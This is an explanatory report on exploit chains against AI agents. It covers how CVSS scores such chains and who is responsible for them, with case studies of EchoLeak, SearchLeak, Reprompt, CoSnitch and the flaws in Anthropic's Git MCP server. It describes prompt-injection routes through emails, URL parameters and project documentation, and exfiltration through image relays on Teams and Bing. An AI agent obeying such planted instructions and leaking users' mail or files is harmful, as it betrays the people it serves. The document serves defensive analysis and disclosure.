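# Severity and Responsibility When Attacks on AI Agents Chain Several Minor Flaws

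## Agents, exploit chains and the way flaws are rated

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads material and acts through tools such as email, files or a browser. An exploit chain is an attack that succeeds only by using several weaknesses, called links, in sequence. A link can be a coding error, or a permission, setting or feature that works exactly as its maker intended. Security teams have an established procedure for a single error in a single product. Someone reports the error, it gets an identifier and a score, and the product's maker fixes it. Chains don't fit this procedure well because the harm comes from the combination of links, and often no single company created that combination.

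In 2025 and 2026, researchers published exploit chains against widely used agents, and at least one chain was part of a real attack. Many of the flaws in these chains were minor, meaning that whoever assessed them individually rated them medium or lower, rejected the report, or considered the behaviour normal. This raises the questions of how severe a whole chain is and who, among the companies and users involved, is responsible for it.

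### From reading to acting

An agent works in a loop. Its software combines standing instructions from the company that built the agent, a list of available tools, and the user's request into one text, which the model continues. If the continuation contains a tool call (the name of a tool plus the values to pass to it), the software runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the text, and the model continues the text again. *AttriGuard* (2026) defines this loop formally: a new step starts only when the model's output contains a pending tool call; otherwise the agent stops and waits for the user. A request to summarise the day's mail may take several rounds, and by the last round strangers have written much of the text.

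Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of tools and supplies a description of each one, which normally goes straight into the text the model reads. Hostile wording in a description can therefore steer the model even if the agent never calls the tool, as *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

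Both tool results and tool descriptions can cross a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The software inserts markers into the text to show where the user's turn ends and a tool's output begins. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), only these markers distinguish the parts, and the model processes all of them through the same mechanism. Prompt injection exploits this. An outsider with no access to the agent places text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a web page, and the agent treats the text as instructions.

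Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s with SQL, the language of databases, when website visitors found that they could type commands into a form and have the database run them. The fix was the parameterised query, which passes input in a way that the database engine can never interpret as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. A database treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing, but a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, so there may never be a complete fix. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", borrowing from an older theory about programs that misuse their authority on someone else's behalf.

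An agent shouldn't ignore every instruction in a tool's output, because some are legitimate. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that asks the visitor to enter a code from their inbox. An agent that refused would fail at the job its user gave it. Developers therefore try to make models better at telling legitimate instructions from malicious ones, by training them to give priority to trusted instructions or by marking outside text as data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews these defences and concludes that they reduce the risk without solving the problem. It cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which injected text succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 about one time in four. That model is several generations old, so the figure should not be read as current.

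*SPA* (2026) distinguishes two ways injected text can affect an agent. It can change which tools the agent uses and in what order, or it can leave the sequence alone and change the values passed to a tool. The second is harder for a person to spot, because an agent that was going to send an email still sends one, only to a different address.

### Four kinds of link

In an invented example, a small travel agency gives its staff an assistant that reads the office mailbox, answers questions about it, and shows the answers in a window that can display pictures. The assistant must ask before it sends any mail. A stranger sends the office an email containing instructions for the assistant. When an employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant follows those instructions. It looks up the date of the office party in an older message and includes in its summary a picture hosted on the stranger's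 server. The window fetches the picture, and the request carries the date to that server. Moving data out to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration. The loss here is trivial, but the same method would work for a customer's passport details.

The stranger's text, an untrusted instruction, is the first link in the chain. If the assistant had only been able to write summaries, the worst result would have been a bad summary, and a developer could reasonably have given the report the lowest priority.

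The next flaw is the over-broad permission, which let the assistant read the whole mailbox when the task needed only the morning's messages. But that access is why the agency wanted an assistant, and while only employees steer it, they see nothing they couldn't look up themselves. David C passes on a strict rule, from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule the assistant could not search old mail while it had a stranger's message in front of it, which would make it much less useful.

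The approval step worked as designed but also failed, because it covered sending mail and the assistant sent none. Approval steps can also fail when people click through prompts without reading them, or when a program mistakes something else for the user's consent. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, who described attacks made easier by a list of pre-approved commands, because the list already included the commands the agent needed.

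Last, another component rendered or fetched something, in this case the window that displayed the summary. The window is ordinary web technology and fetches pictures routinely. Mail programs have shown remote pictures for decades with a small and familiar loss of privacy, because the sender may learn that someone opened the message. Here, however, the window was displaying an answer from the agency's own assistant that a stranger had partly written.

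If any one of the four were missing, the date would stay in the mailbox. Three of them correspond closely to what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The approval step appears in a rule from Meta, which Fogel also cited, that an agent should have no more than two of those properties in a session unless a human approves. Fogel called both framings only helpful heuristics, because researchers have already shown attacks that work with just two of the three properties. An agent that can't send data out can still do damage, for instance by deleting files.

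### The parties

Several parties were involved in the office-party leak. The model developer trained the language model. A component maker supplied a part that others build into their products. Here that part was the software that displays the answers, but it can also be an MCP server, a library or a protocol. The integrator combined the model, tools and interface into the agent that people use. The deployer, the travel agency, installed the agent and granted its permissions. The user was the employee who asked for a summary. The other parties are the attacker and, ideally, a researcher who finds the weakness first and reports it.

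One company can hold several of these roles. A large software firm may train the model, build the assistant and run the mailbox, and someone who installs an agent on a home computer is both deployer and user. The division of roles matters because a firm that controls all four links can choose the cheapest one to fix. If four separate firms control them, each can truthfully say that the attack would have failed if any of the others had acted. The integrator may add that the attack lies outside its threat model, meaning its statement of which attackers and situations the product is meant to withstand.

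### From report to identifier

Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the supplier privately and the two agree on a publication date that leaves time for a fix. *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (WaterISAC, 2026) summarises joint guidance from July 2026, in which agencies from the United States and other countries advise software makers to publish a disclosure policy, define how they sort reports and fix flaws, and bring in an outside coordinator where their own programme falls short.

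If the supplier accepts that the flaw is a vulnerability, it normally gets a CVE, a public identifier that everyone can use to refer to it. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include software companies, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams, assign these identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as either an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The second part of the definition is broad enough to cover much of what agents do. The rules also forbid CNAs from deciding whether to assign a CVE based solely on the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence as an example.

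The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and this CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body (a "Root") must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is not yet public and the supplier finds no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure. MITRE, the American non-profit that serves as a CNA of last resort, handles requests for identifiers, but this does not make it responsible for coordinating disclosure. A supplier that regards a link in an exploit chain as normal behaviour is therefore often the first to decide whether that link counts as a flaw.

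### Eight judgements and a number

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Its owner is FIRST, an American non-profit that supports incident response teams. Under version 3.1, still in wide use, an analyst makes eight judgements, the base metrics. The list of the chosen values is the vector, and anyone who publishes a score has to publish the vector with it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* assigns these numbers to the possible values:

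| Base metric | What the analyst judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 if scope changes) |
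| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must act | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches beyond the security authority of the flawed component | Unchanged or changed; selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the attack destroys | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The three impacts combine first:

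ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS if scope is unchanged, or 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ if it changes

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope changes, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If there is no impact, the score is 0. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

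To set the formula's odd constants, a FIRST working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands by judgement, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced the sorting. A CVSS score therefore summarises expert opinion about severity. It isn't a probability, and the sum of two scores has no defined meaning.

Now score the travel agency's leak as a single event. The attacker works over the network and needs no account. Confidentiality is high, on the view that the assistant could have fetched anything in the mailbox, and the other two impacts are none. Three judgements remain, and an honest analyst could go either way on each. Did the attack require user interaction, when the employee only asked for a summary, as on any other morning? Did scope change, or do the assistant and the mailbox fall under one security authority?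 And is complexity low, which in version 3.1 means that the attacker can expect repeatable success, when a model may obey injected text on Monday and ignore it on Tuesday? The formula gives:

| User interaction | Scope | Complexity low | Complexity high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Unchanged | 6.5, medium | 5.3, medium |
| Required | Changed | 7.4, high | 6.1, medium |
| None | Unchanged | 7.5, high | 5.9, medium |
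| None | Changed | 8.6, high | 6.8, medium |

The same event can score anywhere from 5.3 to 8.6, and if an analyst rates the complexity as high, the entire chain counts as a minor flaw. The links score even lower when rated separately. The picture fetch gets 4.3 if it is scored as a small loss of confidentiality that requires a user to act, and so does the stranger's text if all it can do is distort a summary. The wide permission and the narrow approval step would probably get no score, since few suppliers would call them vulnerabilities. FIRST has guidance on scoring chains, but the eight metrics themselves include no step for deriving a chain's score from the scores of its links.

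FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the scope metric with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for the systems beyond it. It also added a metric for the conditions an attack depends on and split user interaction into passive and active.

The word "minor" is open to dispute for other reasons too. Labels depend on the version of CVSS used. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* shows that a 9.5 is critical in version 3 but high in version 2, which has no critical band. The designers of version 3.1 also accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination of metric values they regarded as high can score 6.6 and be labelled medium. A rating can also depend on the user's settings. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security rated a flaw in one browser agent high by default, and critical for users who had told the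 agent to act without asking. Deployers can account for such differences in their own installation by filling in CVSS's environmental metrics, but the published figure is usually the base score alone.

A flaw's severity score usually comes from the organisation that maintains the product, or from someone scoring on its behalf. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), used to routinely add its own score to a CVE, even when the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) had already supplied one. NIST (2026) ended this practice in April, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and will now rescore such a CVE only on request. The volume has kept growing. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. When a chain runs through three companies' products,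 often only the three suppliers now score it, each rating its own link, and a supplier that sees no vulnerability in its link publishes no score for it.

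## EchoLeak and SearchLeak: chains inside one company's product

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mail, calendar, chats and files that the employee is allowed to open, and a language model writes an answer that appears in a web page. It works like the travel agency's assistant, but on a much larger scale. Researchers have found two chains in it that follow the same broad plan, in which Copilot takes in a stranger's instructions and a request for a picture then carries data out. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed in May 2025. The security company Varonis found SearchLeak, which Microsoft fixed in early June 2026.

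Microsoft built or ran almost every part that these attacks touched, so there was little doubt that it had to fix them. Their severity is less clear, because Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and SearchLeak 6.5, even though the victims of either attack would have lost much the same things.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) started with an email sent to an employee from outside the organisation. The email contained instructions for Copilot, and the employee didn't have to click on anything in it. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with the relevant material, and the model followed the instructions. Copilot's answer then included an image whose address contained sensitive details from the employee's documents. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent those details out in the request.

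Microsoft had defences against most of this, and the chain consists largely of ways past them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes four of these defences and how the attack got past each. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the email read like a note to its human recipient and got through. A filter removed outside links and pictures from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing them. The web page's content security policy limited the domains from which the browser could load pictures. It didn't allow the attacker's server, but it did allow Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch an outside address on request, so the browser reached the attacker's server through Teams. Finally, Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have drawn attention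 to the odd email, but the injected text got Copilot to leave that source out.

Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main chain: the injection, the gap in the filter, and the bypass of the content security policy. Ravia does not count Copilot's access to everything the employee could read, although the attack could not have reached anything valuable without it. Ravia instead blames how the model used that access, and proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from an untrusted source gets a model to draw on trusted data without the user's consent. This is another case of David C's confusable deputy, since a stranger's email could get Copilot to act with the employee's authority.

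Aim Labs developed the attack in stages. The first working version put a hyperlink in Copilot's answer, and the employee had to click it. The researchers then switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically, but the first relay they found, a SharePoint service, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service had no such condition. The stage the researchers reached affected the rating, because a CVSS score describes the attack they ended up with. If Aim Labs had stopped at the hyperlink and Microsoft had kept its other judgements, the score would have been 8.2, high instead of critical, even though the product would have been the same.

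Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application, meaning that it needed no specific action from the victim. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions seem right, because the method of theft was already known, but Aim Labs found a way to get it past several of a large vendor's defences at once without a click.

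### SearchLeak

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) needed one click, on a hyperlink to Microsoft's own website. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) divides the chain into three links.

The entry point was a parameter in a web address. Copilot's enterprise search page, like many sites, accepted a search query in its address, so that a link could open a page of results directly. An ordinary search engine only looks for the words in the query, but Copilot passed them to a language model, which followed them as instructions. An attacker who wrote such a link could therefore give Copilot instructions as if they came from the person who clicked it.

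The page also displayed output before cleaning it. Microsoft knew that answers might contain markup, the code that tells a browser to show a picture, so the page turned markup into harmless text. But it did this only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as the model produced it, so it had already requested the picture before the cleaning began. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first.

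The request still had to leave Microsoft's domains, and, as in EchoLeak, a content security policy restricted where the browser could send it. The policy allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from outside addresses to analyse them. Bing makes those fetches from Microsoft's servers, where the browser's policy has no effect. A flaw that lets an attacker make a server send such requests is called server-side request forgery.

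Varonis demonstrated the attack by stealing the subject line of an email. It said the same attack could steal message contents, meeting details and any indexed file the employee could open. Subject lines alone could be valuable, since many services put one-time security codes in them.

Varonis argues that every link was necessary. Without the address parameter, the attacker couldn't have put markup into the answer. Without the race condition, the page would have neutralised the markup, and without Bing's fetch, the browser would have blocked the request. Varonis also points out that two of the three links are old types of flaw. Server-side request forgery has been known for more than a decade, and security researchers have documented plenty of cleaning steps that run too late. On this view, the new element is the model, which let an outsider reach old bugs that had been inaccessible.

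The argument holds for SearchLeak, but it doesn't extend to the theft of data from Copilot in general. EchoLeak achieved much the same theft with an email in place of the address parameter, a gap in a filter in place of the race condition, and Teams in place of Bing. Each weakness was necessary only because of the particular route the attacker took and the defences Microsoft had put along it. (How to divide blame among necessary links is a question for causal theory and the law.)

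Microsoft rated only the whole chain, so there are no separate scores to show whether the three links were minor flaws. Varonis says only that each "might seem manageable" alone. Two of them look like normal behaviour when considered separately, since carrying a query in a web address is a convenience and an image search has to fetch images. The third, a race condition, was a real programming error, but it could not harm anyone until hostile markup reached the page.

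### How the scores came apart

The full CVE record for EchoLeak, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, contains Microsoft's vector. The attacker works over the network, needs no account and faces low complexity. No user interaction is required, scope changes, confidentiality loss is high, integrity loss is low and availability is unaffected. The formula for version 3.1 then gives:

ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) = 0.6568

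Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

For SearchLeak, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) has the same values for network access, complexity, accounts, confidentiality and availability. It differs in requiring user interaction, leaving scope unchanged and recording no loss of integrity:

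Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

Base score = 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) arrived at 7.5. NIST had stopped routinely rescoring CVEs in April 2026, but the change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that an NVD analyst added a separate vector for SearchLeak on 8 June. It matches Microsoft's in every metric except user interaction, which the analyst set to "none". That one change raises exploitability from 2.835 to 3.887 and the total to 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. User interaction therefore explains the whole gap between the two SearchLeak scores. (The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026) told readers that NVD also had 6.5. The change log contradicts this.)

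Microsoft was right on this metric, because the victim had to click. NVD's analyst may not have known about the click, since the public description on 8 June was a single sentence about command injection and Varonis published its account a week later. NVD's comparisons of its own values with suppliers' show how its analysts handle such gaps. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/23/2026* (2026), an analyst changed the value for another Microsoft flaw from "none" to "required" after identifying browsing, clicking or file interaction. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 05/08/2026* (2026), an analyst chose the more severe value of a different metric because information was lacking. But Microsoft's vector already indicated that a user had to act, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

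The distance between SearchLeak and EchoLeak is larger, at 2.8 points. Changing Microsoft's SearchLeak vector one metric at a time shows where it comes from:

| Microsoft's SearchLeak vector | Score | Added |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.5, medium | |
| With no user interaction | 7.5, high | 1.0 |
| With changed scope as well | 8.6, high | 1.1 |
| With low integrity loss as well, which makes it EchoLeak's vector | 9.3, critical | 0.7 |

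Only the click reflects a clear difference between the attacks, and even that is debatable, because EchoLeak also needed the employee to ask Copilot a question that would bring up the stranger's email. When Varonis wrote about Reprompt, an earlier one-click chain, it presented its own attack as less demanding than EchoLeak because the victim never had to ask the assistant anything. Microsoft and NVD both scored EchoLeak as needing no interaction, probably because employees with an assistant ask it questions all day, whereas an attacker has to lure someone into clicking a link. That distinction is sensible, but the base metric depends only on whether someone other than the attacker must act.

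The other two differences, in scope and integrity, are hard to justify. In both chains, a weakness in Copilot exposed data from mail and file services to an outside server. If that changes the scope in EchoLeak, it should also change it in SearchLeak. Common ownership of Copilot and those services doesn't settle whether the scope changes, because FIRST's specification defines a security authority as the mechanism that controls access to something, whichever company owns it. On integrity, both attackers shaped what Copilot wrote. An analyst who rated scope and integrity the same way for both chains would score them at most 1.2 points apart, whichever ratings they chose. The rest of the gap comes from Microsoft judging similar facts differently a year later.

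NVD gave EchoLeak 7.5, the same score and vector it later gave SearchLeak. Its analysts seem to need explicit evidence before they accept a change of scope, and a one-sentence advisory rarely identifies the security boundary being crossed. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/26/2026* (2026) gives the lack of an identified boundary as the reason for overruling Microsoft on another flaw.

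CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, did judge EchoLeak worse than SearchLeak. It sorts vulnerabilities with a short set of questions instead of a formula. According to GCVE, CISA judged that attackers could automate EchoLeak and that its technical impact was total. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) reports that CISA judged SearchLeak not automatable and its technical impact partial. The automation answer makes sense, since an attacker can send emails in bulk but can't make people click. The partial impact is puzzling if the attacker could reach the same mailbox with either attack.

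Microsoft also rates flaws as critical, important, moderate or low, separately from CVSS, and it rated SearchLeak critical despite the medium CVSS score. Its published scale for AI systems classes the theft of another user's data by prompt injection as critical if it needs no user interaction, and as important if it needs one or more clicks. Read literally, that makes SearchLeak important. But Microsoft treats the scale as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Its separate scale for online services depends on how sensitive the data is, which could justify a higher rating for a mailbox full of security codes. Microsoft's scale for Windows also covers a simple kind of chain. If a flaw can combine with intended behaviour to produce a more serious class of vulnerability, it gets the more serious rating. That rule would suit SearchLeak well if applied to Copilot, since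 two of the three links in the chain were features. The advisory doesn't explain the label, so these possible reasons are only guesses.

At least one other Copilot flaw has SearchLeak's mismatch between label and score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) describes a flaw from March 2026 that Microsoft labelled critical but scored 5.3. Its CVSS vector is the same as SearchLeak's, but with high attack complexity. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another critical Copilot flaw, from October 2025, with the same vector and 9.3 score as EchoLeak. Within about a year, Microsoft gave its top label to Copilot flaws four points apart on CVSS. A security team that sorts its work by score would have left two of these flaws for later, even though sorting by label would have put them all first.

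A rating of "high" seems about right for SearchLeak. Counting both the required click and a change of scope gives a score of 7.4, which reflects the need to lure someone into clicking and the fact that one click exposed everything that person could read.

### What a single owner could do

Microsoft supplied the assistant, the web page, the mail and file services behind it, and the two services that relayed the stolen data. It did not supply the language model, which according to Ravia was OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak. Neither CVE record mentions OpenAI, and Microsoft completed both repairs on its own service. Because Microsoft was both integrator and component maker, it could repair each chain without first persuading another company that the problem existed.

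It was also the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. It assigned one CVE to each chain and scored the chain as a single event, so nobody had to derive a total from separate ratings. This made the severity of the combination public.

Customers had nothing to install in either case. Microsoft told them that it had already fully mitigated SearchLeak and had issued the CVE for transparency, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that EchoLeak required no customer action either. As far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting or user caution would have prevented EchoLeak, so it is hard to hold the deployer responsible for anything beyond buying the product. Deployers could do slightly more about SearchLeak. Varonis advises companies to watch for suspicious Copilot hyperlinks, and The Next Web adds that indexing less content would limit what a future flaw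 could reach. These measures reduce the loss or help to detect it, but they wouldn't have fixed any of the three flaws in the chain.

One drawback of a single company owning the whole chain is that outsiders learn little about it. Both CVE records describe a command injection in Copilot that discloses information, but neither mentions Teams, Bing or the late cleaning of output. Another company whose assistant trusts a domain that fetches outside addresses would not learn of the risk from these records. The useful details came from Aim Labs and Varonis. Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory also doesn't specify which links in the chain the company changed, so readers can't tell whether it fixed one or all three.

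Owning the product didn't make Microsoft's repairs quick either. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft took about five months to fix Reprompt and about eight to fix CoSnitch, another chain that Varonis found in Copilot. Some of that time may have gone into finding repairs that didn't break the product for other users, but the public accounts don't explain the delays.

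Nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak or SearchLeak. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also records no exploitation in the wild. Microsoft marked SearchLeak as not exploited, and CISA assessed it the same way. Most of this assurance comes from Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to see misuse, but outsiders can do little to check it.

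### What the fixes left in place

Before publishing SearchLeak, Varonis found another chain, Reprompt, which it reported in August 2025 and Microsoft patched in January 2026. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The attack used the same entry point as SearchLeak later did, a parameter in a web address that the model read as instructions. A safeguard was meant to keep private details out of Copilot's outgoing web requests, but it checked only the initial request, so later requests could still leak them. Varonis suspects Microsoft limited the check to save time. The attacker's server could then send further instructions based on what Copilot had already revealed. Copilot fetched the web addresses itself, so the attack did not need a race condition or Bing.

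In the same post, Varonis assured enterprise customers that Reprompt didn't affect them. This was accurate, but the enterprise search page turned out to accept instructions through its URL as well. Varonis writes that this surprised its researchers, because the enterprise version is supposed to have additional safeguards.

The January patch doesn't seem to have closed the entry point in the consumer version either. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click chain in Copilot Personal that begins with instructions in a web address. Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft shipped the patches on 18 August 2026, so this related opening was still unpatched when Varonis published SearchLeak in June. United Nations University reports a CVSS score of 8.8 for CoSnitch, 2.3 points above SearchLeak, although both attacks take one click. CoSnitch could alter Copilot's stored memory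 as well as leak data, so harm to integrity may account for part of the difference.

The data also left by similar routes. Aim Labs first got data out through SharePoint and then through Teams, and SearchLeak used Bing. Bing was already on the list, published in Ravia's 2025 report, of domains from which Copilot's page could load pictures. After EchoLeak, checking every listed domain for services that fetch outside addresses might have caught Bing's image search a year earlier. This is easier to see in hindsight, because the list had dozens of entries and a domain such as Bing's hosts many services, each with its own features.

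The evidence indicates that each patch stopped the chain researchers had reported but left the same kinds of weakness available for another chain. The Next Web went too far in concluding that each of the three disclosures bypassed protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. EchoLeak's instructions arrived by email and SearchLeak's through the page's URL, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft meant its EchoLeak patch to cover URLs. Reprompt concerned a different product. No one has shown that the exact route used in EchoLeak or Reprompt reopened after it was fixed.

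In its guidance for developers, Microsoft attributes indirect prompt injection partly to the fact that AI systems can't distinguish a user's input from outside content. It doesn't claim to have removed this weakness, and it recommends several layers of defence for that reason. Some layers are probabilistic, such as a classifier that catches most hostile text, and others are deterministic, such as a rule that always blocks a certain kind of request. For its own defence, Microsoft (2025) says it hardens instructions, marks untrusted text, uses detection tools, limits the damage through data governance and user consent, and deterministically blocks known exfiltration methods.

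EchoLeak had to chain several flaws because Microsoft had layered several defences, so the length of the chain partly reflects the work Microsoft had put into preventing such attacks. This counts somewhat in Microsoft's favour. Layering also means that a weakness in one defence may look minor only because another defence is still working.

Blocking known exfiltration methods could stop the Teams relay after Aim Labs had reported it, but Bing's image search was a different service and remained usable. Marking outside text as untrusted would probably have done little against SearchLeak either, because the attacker's words arrived where the employee's own query belongs. Varonis gives developers broader advice, which is to clean output at the moment of display and to treat any allowed domain that fetches URLs on request as a possible route for stolen data. Either measure would have stopped SearchLeak,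 and neither depends on a model recognising hostile text.

The entry point is harder to remove because people use it for legitimate purposes, and businesses also use it to promote themselves. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one of these buttons opens an assistant through an address that also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The companies wanted favourable recommendations rather than anyone's mail, but they relied on the same weakness as SearchLeak, which is that the assistant treats any text in the address as its user's request.

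## The Git server for MCP: three flaws that needed a second tool

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak and SearchLeak by itself because it ran nearly everything those attacks touched. No one was in that position for the attack on mcp-server-git, because its worst result depended on tools that users had combined themselves for ordinary reasons.

Git is a program that keeps the history of a folder of files, called a repository, so that programmers can compare versions and undo changes. The MCP server mcp-server-git lets an agent use Git. Anthropic maintained it as a reference implementation, an example to show other developers how to build such a server. In January 2026 Cyata, a startup that sells security for AI agents, published three flaws in it, which Anthropic had already fixed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) quotes Cyata's chief executive, Shahar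 Tal, who called mcp-server-git the server that "developers are expected to copy". Its mistakes could therefore spread to servers that other people wrote.

### Three missing checks

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* traces each flaw to a missing check. Whoever installs the server can restrict it to one repository, but the server didn't check that tool calls named that repository (CVE-2025-68145). The tool for creating repositories didn't check where it created them (CVE-2025-68143). The tools for comparing and switching versions didn't check that the text they passed to Git named a version, so Git could treat it as an option that changed what the command did (CVE-2025-68144).

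An attacker reached all three flaws through prompt injection, by planting text in a project's documentation, a bug report or a web page that the agent would read. The official record for the third flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), describes the unchecked values as "user-controlled", which may explain the mistake. A programmer who believes that the user's own agent supplies the values has little reason to distrust them, but in this case the attacker supplied them.

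With only the Git server, the attacker could destroy files on the user's computer or have the agent load off-limits files into the model's context. Cyata notes that the flaws gave no direct way to send those files out, so stealing them would have required another step in the attack.

Attackers couldn't run their own code through the Git server alone, because it gave them no way to write files with contents they chose. Git can run programs named in a repository's settings, and those settings are ordinary files. Attackers could write them through the Filesystem MCP server, Anthropic's official server for file operations, or through a code editor with a built-in agent. Cyata says most setups at the time had at least one of the two, though some of these routes have since become more restricted. The second tool didn't need a flaw of its own, because it is meant to write files.

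Some coverage did not make this distinction. Arghire's *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure* reports that attackers could run code, read files and delete files, "with the attack working against any configuration". That is right for reading and deleting files, but running code required the second tool.

### What a triager could know in June

Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for software makers. The report showed that the ignored restriction and the unchecked creation of repositories together let an agent read files elsewhere on the computer. The next day it was marked "informative", the label for a report that may be useful but doesn't call for a fix.

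Cyata's researchers kept looking for an attack that did more direct harm. On 6 July they sent a second report describing the third flaw, with a working demonstration of code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The three CVEs appeared on 17 December, 176 days after the first report.

Nobody had yet shown code execution in June, when the triager dismissed the first report within a day. That report described an agent reading more of its user's files than it should, but no way to get their contents out. Coding agents often have permission to read much of the user's disk anyway. For anyone to lose data, an attacker would have had to get hostile text in front of the agent, the model would have had to follow it, and another tool would have had to send the data out.

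A triager can also argue that most such reports lead nowhere. Missing checks are common, and people who report them often can't say what an attacker would gain. Testing every combination isn't practical either, since twenty MCP servers make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting editors and settings. If a security team rated every missing check as though the tool that makes it most dangerous were also installed, it would mark nearly everything as urgent, and the truly urgent reports would be harder to find.

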